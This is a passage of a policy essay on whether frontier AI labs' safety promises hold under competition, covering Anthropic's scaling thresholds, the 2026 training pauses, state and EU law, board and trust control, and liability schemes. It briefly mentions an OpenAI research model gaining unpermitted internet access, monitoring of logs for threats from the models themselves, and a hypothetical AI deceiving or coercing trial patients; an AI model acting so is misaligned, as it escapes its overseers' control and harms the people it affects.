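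METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed they posed little catastrophic risk. Zinner reports that METR derived an acceleration factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed it.

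A result this close to the threshold leaves a lot of room for judgment, and Anthropic had revised the threshold in July. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. A lab that wanted to avoid its obligations could have used that room for judgment to delay the announcement. Anthropic instead declared the threshold met based on a forecast, which counts in its favour. But the declaration required little sacrifice, because it did not oblige the company to stop anything.

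The threshold triggers mostly a programme of work. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security and to log all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for threats from staff or from the models themselves. It also plans to systematically test its models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, and to get better at finding holes in its own safeguards. An independent reviewer must examine its risk reports. Anthropic did some of this work before the trigger, launching the security projects by April and, in October, reaching its goal for finding holes.

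The recommendations for the industry are much harder to meet. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even the best-resourced states could not steal its models or use them to become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own. Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined somewhat differently. It required safeguards at that threshold, and Anthropic pledged at the time not to train or deploy without them. The rewrite therefore removed a possible duty to halt, nine months before Anthropic announced that it had reached that threshold's successor.

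The announcement could still make Appendix A relevant, because the clear-lead scenario covers highly capable models that Anthropic will "imminently develop". But Anthropic would be obliged to delay only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor was close. Such evidence is hard to imagine with OpenAI and Google competing at the frontier. Anthropic has said it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

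### The pauses of 2026

While the written duties weakened, lab leaders called for a slowdown. In June, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation with the power to slow frontier development, as The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reported. In September, Amodei published a three-step plan. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios.

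Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and evaluators have since started work. The other two steps need partners. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown by Anthropic. He adds that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Telling shareholders this makes it harder for a lab to stop.

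Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The cash could carry the company through a short pause, so refusing to pause for a few months would be a choice. A long halt would be harder, because the bills for computing power would keep arriving while sales suffered. A lab has one less reason to break a pause pledge if it has worked out the cost in advance. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before boards approve any launch, they should have a 90-day delay costed to find out whether using the safeguard would itself cause a financial crisis.

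Then some labs did pause. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to Axios. A more serious interruption followed after a research model gained limited access to the internet. As OpenAI later described in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It then resumed frontier training without live internet access.

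Anthropic followed on 30 November with its delay to pretraining, which is to last at least six weeks. It could extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Unlike OpenAI in September, Anthropic was not responding to a particular incident.

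Two leading labs stopped some of their most valuable work in the middle of a race, though no competitor had agreed to do the same. These decisions count against the simplest wrong-way reading, which is that no lab will stop while its rivals keep going. A model that gets onto the internet without permission threatens the company that built it, so the event that makes a pause necessary can also make managers more willing to order one, which is a right-way effect. Whether this effect outweighs competitive pressure probably depends on how visible the danger is and how close the nearest rival is.

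The pauses were small, however. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, around 5 to 7% of its length. Much of the progress continues without the new model, through smaller-scale research. The estimate doesn't capture the delay's full value, because the delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those could matter even if capabilities arrived on schedule. But it does suggest that Anthropic gave up little of its position in the race.

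Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, even as the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies. The rise may mean that caution harms a lab less than the collective-action argument assumes, in which case the pressure against keeping a pledge is weaker than it looks. Or it may mean only that investors expected this particular delay to be harmless. A single day's trading isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

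Neither company said that a competitor clause had required its 2026 pauses. The pauses are useful evidence of what the labs' current leaders are willing to do, but those leaders chose the timing, scope and length, and a promise has to hold even when someone else chooses the timing. Amodei writes that he considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A company would find it hardest to reach that conclusion with a rival a few weeks behind and $800 billion committed to computing power.

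Anthropic may face a version of this choice soon. It plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and must decide at about the same time whether to start the postponed training run. If its safeguards were still inadequate and a less careful competitor had just moved ahead, version 3.4 would let it start the run. Waiting in those circumstances would be much stronger evidence of restraint than anything a lab did in 2026.

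## Who can enforce a published safety promise

If Anthropic went ahead with a training run before its safeguards were ready, someone other than its managers would have to stop it. A regulator or a court might do so, and so might the board of directors, because a body with a public mission chooses most or all of the directors at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What the law requires of a framework

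California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53*, they must publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

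SB 53 lets each lab decide what its framework contains. A lab breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or misstates its compliance, though there is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, and did not prevent the change. SB 53 may therefore raise the share of remaining commitments that labs keep in a crisis, but the threat of a fine also gives labs a reason to promise less, and a lab that sees a crisis coming can weaken its commitments first.

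New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's legislators had made a similar cut while drafting SB 53, from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

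The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it, and Meta declined. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and explain any changes to it. They also agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. That duty has no exception for companies racing a careless rival, although each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models.

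### Fines and the cost of a delay

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. The last column of the table compares the largest penalties with that figure.

| Law | Who can seek or impose a penalty | Largest penalty | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General only | $1m per violation | 8 minutes |
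| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services also enforces parts of the Act | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | 8 minutes; 24 minutes |
| EU, AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15m if that is higher | 11 days |

If delaying a new model by three months cost Anthropic only 1% of its revenue over that time, it would lose $168 million. To match that, California's Attorney General would have to prove 168 violations and win the maximum fine for each. A lab found to have broken the law might lose more from departing customers or investor lawsuits than from the fine, but those losses are hard to predict. The maximum European fine would be about $2 billion if Anthropic earned at the same rate for a year, which is more than a modest delay would cost.

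None of these penalties rises with what a lab stands to gain in a close race. The European fine grows with a company's past revenue, but a lab that expects to win a decisive lead is thinking about future revenue.

Older laws can sometimes reach further. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its consumer-protection statute, among other laws, alleging that they concealed the risks of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reported that the state is asking for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, an injunction, and disgorgement, which means handing over the profits of the wrongdoing. Disgorgement suits this problem better than a fixed fine because it grows with what the company gained. An injunction could stop the conduct if a court granted it in time.

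### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level and that the company had released the model without them.

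OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't necessary, because it read the framework as requiring them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release (Fortune, 2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The allegation remains unproven, though the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

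OpenAI may have been right about what its framework meant. But it interpreted its own rule in its own favour at release, and a regulator could have corrected it only afterwards. According to PolicyRisk, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so the Midas Project could only complain.

### Federal override and Amodei's proposal

State enforcement may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to limit state regulation of AI and directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stands unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. New York amended its own law three months after the order. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, every American lab's framework would become voluntary again at the same time. This would be a general wrong-way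 risk if it happened because the government had decided that the country was in a race.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Each frontier lab would have to assess its risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the lab. The law would let the government block a risky training run. A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

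Assessments, tests and resident evaluators would show outsiders what a lab was doing but leave the decision to its managers. The power to block training would take that decision away from them, whatever they believed about their rivals. The waiting period would do the same for one narrower decision, without anyone first having to prove the model dangerous. Because the wait would apply to every frontier lab the law covered, none of them would fall behind another by obeying, though they could fall behind foreign labs outside the law.

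The blocking power would still work only if officials were willing to use it. If they thought a Chinese lab was about to take the lead, they might hesitate for the same reasons a chief executive would. A fixed wait is less vulnerable to this because it needs no new decision. No part of the plan is law yet, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

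### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Directors should hear about a danger before a regulator does. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for staff and to brief their officers and directors every quarter. It is less certain that directors can act on a warning. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

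At that time, a non-profit's board controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, and investors had no vote on the board's membership. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. By Sunday night, talks about Altman's return had broken down and the board had appointed a second interim chief executive.

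On Monday Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

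The board's legal power was intact, and no court had found that it exceeded its authority, but it would soon have been in charge of a company with almost no staff. The employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The wrong-way risk is that the more valuable a lab's models become, the more its staff and suppliers lose if the board stops work, and the easier it is for a dismissed chief executive to find backing elsewhere.

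Others blame the way the board used its power. A law firm's review commissioned by OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety. The review also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. On this reading, the structure might have worked if the directors had gathered their evidence, lined up a successor and explained themselves to the staff. Employees were told very little, and they might also have reacted differently if they had been told that a model was dangerous.

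That criticism seems fair, and it makes the episode weak evidence of how staff would respond to a halt on safety grounds. But a board facing a dangerous model might not have weeks to prepare its case, and warning the main investor could give management time to organise against the board. If the board's power works only when directors use it skilfully and in their own time, it is less useful in an emergency.

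### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust before OpenAI's crisis, with trustees who have no financial stake in the company. As the valuation rises, employees stand to lose more money by stopping something, but the trustees don't. Each of the seven co-founders, by contrast, owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, though all have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

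When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it gave the founders a special share as well. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October prospectus, the trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the seven-seat board. The founders' company holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

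| Seats | Who chooses the director | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Founders, through the Class F share | If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in proportion to the ordinary shareholders |
| 3 | The trust | None |
| 1, the "designated" director | The trust | A board committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice, or a removal without cause, and send the decision to a vote of employees |

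The condition on the designated seat comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If the trust and the founders fell out, each could fill three seats with people who agreed with them, and the designated director would have the deciding vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. So the founders have a say in whether the employees get to choose the designated director.

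In late October the trust didn't have a majority in practice because one of its four board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the flotation.

The rules for changing the trust have also changed. Before the flotation, a supermajority of investors could terminate it, according to Fortune (2026). The charter also provided a separate route, which was to convert the Class T share into an ordinary one, but loops notes that this required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholder. The new structure adds Class E shares, which give employees other than the founders a vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus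 that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. Ordinary shareholders cannot do this, because the founders outvote them.

Anthropic's founders and staff may be able to defeat the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. A vote is more orderly and may protect the company from trustees who act rashly. But the trust is then weakest when the trustees want to stop something that both founders and employees want to continue, which is most likely when the work is very valuable. Employees could equally side with the trustees, especially if Amodei is right that people choose Anthropic for its safety practices.

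The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trust's share has no expiry date. The trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their successors by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

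Few outsiders can go to court if the trust fails to do its job. Sharma reports that a shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of the voting power for a year and must keep that stake throughout the case. The 10% is calculated without counting the founders' special share or any shares the trustees own. At Anthropic's valuation, such a stake is worth tens of billions of dollars, and nobody who first bought shares at the flotation could qualify before November 2027. The company, the founders' company and the voting trustees have their own rights to enforce the agreement, but members of the public, whom the trust exists to protect, are not listed among those who can.

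Even with a firm majority, the trust could usually stop a model only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, and the board would then have to overrule the chief executive. Under Anthropic's own policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a model's risk assessment is adequate. However, Anthropic needs the trust's approval of the risk report when it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar dangers. This gives the trust a direct veto in the kind of race where management's judgment is least reliable, although Anthropic can amend the policy that creates the veto.

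Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Suppliers could also put pressure on Anthropic, as Microsoft did on OpenAI. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, in shares without general votes. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights over financing and unpaid rent that their shares don't, but cautions that this doesn't prove any supplier has used those rights as leverage.

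### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public mission alongside shareholders' interests. Its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake in the business. Under an agreement with California's Attorney General, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

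OpenAI's committee has a wider power to halt a release than the Anthropic trust, whose veto applies only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to its rivals. In other cases the trust would have to work through the directors, while the committee can act by itself. The committee's power is also less exposed to the loophole in SB 53. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates makes the final release decision, but the committee could still refuse a release even if OpenAI loosened the framework. And because the Attorney General is a party to the agreement, OpenAI cannot quietly rewrite it as it could a voluntary policy.

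The weakness is that many of the Foundation's directors, who hold the power, also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept the two boards partly separate. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

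The agreement could change under commercial pressure. One expert told Fortune that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, a power no outsider had when Anthropic rewrote its pause pledge. But the committee has not yet faced a public test like the one in 2023, with a chief executive determined to release a model and several thousand employees whose shares depend on the release.

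## Liability for harm larger than a lab can pay

If a lab releases a dangerous model, people injured by the model can sue the lab for damages under tort law, even if they have no contract with it. The prospect of paying damages is meant to deter the lab from taking excessive risks, and the payment is meant to compensate the victims. If the harm exceeds what the lab can pay, the deterrent is weaker and the victims aren't fully compensated.

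Labs can afford many claims. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) calls the largest in history. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, so it could also pay for a disaster like the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the worldwide cost of that attack at roughly $10 billion. A disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, at an estimated $125 billion, would take nearly all of the cash. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, more than 120 times what Anthropic holds.

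### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this weakens deterrence. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with a $100,000 liability the same as one with a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have.

In a simple version of Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and h is the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. But a firm with assets of y, where y is less than h, cannot pay more than y, so it minimises x + p(x)y instead. It takes only as much care as it would if the harm were equal to its assets.

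Suppose an AI model could cause $500 billion of harm, and that spending $3 billion on safeguards would cut the probability from 2% to 1%. The safeguards would prevent $5 billion in expected harm (1% of $500 billion), so they are worth buying. Whether the lab buys them depends on how much it could lose.

| Whose loss counts | Loss in an accident | Expected loss avoided | Worth spending $3bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
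| Society's | $500bn | $5bn | Yes |
| A lab's, if it can lose only $130bn | $130bn | $1.3bn | No |
| The owners', if they would lose a company worth $1tn | $1tn | $10bn | Yes |

The lab in the second row may also build models that cost society more than they are worth. Without the safeguards, it expects to pay 2% of $130 billion, or $2.6 billion, so it would build a model worth $4 billion. Even with the safeguards, that model would cost society $8 billion, with $3 billion for the safeguards and $5 billion in remaining expected harm.

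These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, and Shavell found that this gives firms a stronger incentive to take care. Spending the $3 billion would then remove the lab's entire 2% risk of losing its assets, instead of half of it. The spending would be worthwhile for a lab with $150 billion in assets, compared with $300 billion under strict liability.

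Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites studies of environmental liability that find strong signs of the problem. Firms can also reduce what victims are able to collect. *Strategic judgment proofing*, a 2006 economics article, models an entrepreneur who borrows against the firm's assets so that lenders rank ahead of accident victims in bankruptcy.

### What shareholders stand to lose

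Trout objects that the simple model counts a firm's current assets but not its future profits. Investors in a frontier lab are paying mostly for those profits, which a catastrophe could destroy. The owners in the table's last row would therefore buy the safeguards even if the lab's cash covered only a quarter of the harm.

Trout was somewhat surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the full damages it might owe, was not the main reason for AI companies to take too little care. Trout does not think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident.

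But a high share price can deter an accident without compensating anyone if one happens. A lab worth $1 trillion could raise a lot of money by selling new shares before an accident, but its shares might be almost worthless afterwards. As a source of compensation, the lab's market value has specific wrong-way risk, like a borrower's own bonds posted as collateral.

Liability is also an unreliable deterrent. The owners of a lab worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, whether the harm is $1 trillion or $10 trillion. As the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in Noema, a company that is already bankrupt has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm. A lab would therefore gain nothing financially from safeguards that made the worst accidents less severe but still large enough to bankrupt it.

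The owners' incentive to take care also shrinks as the share price falls. If the lab were worth $200 billion, its owners would gain only $2 billion from the safeguards and would not pay for them. A general fall in AI share prices could push several labs below the value at which safeguards are worth their cost to the owners.

Competition can have the same effect while share prices are high. Suppose installing the safeguards delays the model, and the delay adds one percentage point to the risk that a rival wins the market and leaves the company worthless. The owners lose an expected $10 billion, which cancels everything they gain from a safer model. Trout suspects that many start-ups see falling behind as a more vivid threat to their survival than a rare liability.

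### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He proposes that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm related to one of those disasters, so that the lab pays before the catastrophe, while it can still afford to.

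His example, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking a risky drug. Some of them fall ill and sue. If deploying the system had also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, its developer would pay a millionth of the value of human extinction on top of compensation for the patients' injuries. Each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages would be

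S = N × (Cₚ/Cₜ) × (Eₚ/Eₐ)

N is the expected harm that the lab could never practically pay for. Cₚ is the plaintiff's compensation, and Cₜ is the total harm the lab could be expected to pay for. Eₚ measures how strongly precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe. Eₐ is the average of Eₚ across all such injuries.

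In the $500 billion example, the lab can pay $130 billion, which leaves $370 billion unpaid. At a 2% probability, N is $7.4 billion, and the safeguards would halve it to $3.7 billion. The lab would therefore expect to save $3.7 billion in punitive damages as well as $1.3 billion in ordinary damages. The total of $5 billion equals society's gain, so the lab would buy the safeguards.

Collecting damages after a near miss, while the lab is still solvent, avoids much of the wrong-way risk. But the money goes to the victims of the near miss, so the victims of a later catastrophe would get nothing extra unless the law put part of it into a fund.

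The lab may also be unable to pay for a near miss, because the rarer near misses are, the more a court has to charge for each one. If the chance of a near miss were only 5%, a court would have to charge $148 billion for one to keep the expected payment at $7.4 billion, and the lab has $130 billion. Weil, in the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, concedes that the scheme would not work well where decision-makers expect few warning shots. He also recognises that a lab might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones, which is why the formula gives more weight to injuries closely tied to the catastrophic risk.

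A very dangerous model creates a similar problem. If a court valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, a lab would owe $80 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. For a chance of one in 100,000, it would owe $800 billion, which it could not pay. The method therefore also has some wrong-way risk.

Somebody also has to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Weil suggests that evaluators test whether a model could follow a particular route to it, and whether it would. The jury would then ask what a reasonable person with the lab's information would have expected at the time of training or release. In a LawAI commentary, Weil responds to the objection that nobody can estimate such a risk well. He says the difficulty isn't unique to liability, because a regulator deciding whether to allow a training run would need a similar estimate.

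American law would have to change first, because it reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that has not happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. More recently, Weil has argued for compulsory liability insurance in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026).

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover otherwise uninsurable disasters and charge every developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, so a lab would pay even if its models had never hurt anyone or come close to it. Victims would then rely on the government's ability to pay, and no payment could compensate anyone for human extinction.

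### Proving that the lab is responsible

Victims cannot collect until they establish that the lab is liable. In most cases they must currently prove that the lab failed to take reasonable care, which means identifying a precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil notes that not building the model doesn't count as such a precaution. He favours strict liability instead, which American courts already apply to some abnormally dangerous activities.

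Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that a lab was careless, but they would still have to show that its model caused the harm. Weil expects victims to be able to show this for many AI accidents because, unlike damage from greenhouse gases, the accidents can often be traced to a particular system. That seems right for a model that breaks into a hospital's computers from its developer's own servers. Showing causation would be much harder after a biological attack whose perpetrator had consulted three companies' models and several textbooks.

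Some harms fall outside liability even when their cause is fairly clear. Weil writes for LawAI that if one lab's breakthrough makes its rivals hurry and one of them has an accident, it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first lab responsible.

Evidence can also become harder to get as the stakes rise, because a lab facing a ruinous claim has more reason to conceal what happened. Trout describes a precedent in cyber insurance, where lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the breached company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout recommends disclosure rules and no-fault liability for catastrophes.

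Strict liability can give a judgment-proof lab less incentive to take care than negligence would. In the earlier example, a lab with $200 billion would buy the safeguards under a negligence rule that courts applied accurately, but not under strict liability. Strict liability is still probably the better choice for frontier AI, because a court would struggle to say what proper care required for a model that its developers don't fully understand. But the size of the lab's assets matters more under strict liability.

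### How nuclear plants share the cost

The American nuclear industry has faced both problems. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant owners must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In return, the Act limits their liability. Companies had been unwilling to build nuclear plants while facing potentially huge claims, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

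Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible surcharge of 5%. Together, these sources would provide about $16.3 billion for one accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

The first layer worked well in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million then available, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator.

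No accident has required the second layer. The NRC says it "contains about $15 billion", but owners have only promised to pay that money after an accident, through retrospective premiums. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The annual limit makes an accident at one plant less likely to bankrupt the owners of others, but victims may have to wait for compensation.

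Every year, each owner must prove that it could pay its deferred premiums. Under *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums*, the NRC accepts several kinds of proof, and they differ in wrong-way risk. Government securities in an escrow account, held by a third party, would keep their value after a nuclear accident. A financial statement showing enough cash flow is also acceptable, but the cash might stop if regulators shut down similar reactors.

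There are backups if an owner defaults. In 2004, the insurers' pool would advance up to $30 million in a year, enough to cover three reactors at the premiums of the time. It also required guarantees from the parent companies of plants owned by limited liability companies. As a further backup, the NRC agrees to pay any premium that an owner doesn't and then seek repayment. GAO found in 2025 that rating agencies generally consider the owners' ability to meet their obligations adequate or strong, but those ratings don't show how the owners would fare after a major accident.

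The pool is also small compared with the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public and required government help. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay the rest, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy. Supporters answer that victims get an assured source of money, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

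### Whether rival labs could pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier lab caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the harm, the other frontier labs would cover the rest. Each lab's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. The plan is based on the state funds through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor.

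Shared liability is attractive mainly because a lab that might have to pay for a rival's mistakes has a reason to watch the rival and share safety techniques with it before an accident happens. But labs might take more risks if others shared the bill. Friedman's simplest solution is for the others to pay only after the responsible lab has exhausted its own resources. He adds that the public already bears this cost when a lab cannot pay, and that companies fearing a reckless rival would have more reason to restrain it.

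How much of the money victims would receive depends on the rivals' finances after the disaster. In the $500 billion example, the responsible lab pays $130 billion, leaving $370 billion unpaid. If four rivals split that equally, each owes $92.5 billion. But if the disaster damaged confidence in AI generally, a rival that depended entirely on AI might be able to raise only $20 billion.

| Rivals after the accident | Paid by the rivals | Total for victims | Rivals' performance rate |
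|---|---|---|---|
| All four can pay in full | $370bn | $500bn | 100% |
| Two can pay in full, two can raise $20bn each | $225bn | $355bn | 61% |
| All four can raise only $20bn each | $80bn | $210bn | 22% |

Victims get more in every row than the $130 billion they would get from the responsible lab alone. But the outcomes in the last two rows are more likely than they would be if labs failed for unrelated reasons. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to hurt every AI company, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for a generation. This is general wrong-way risk, as it was with the bond insurers.

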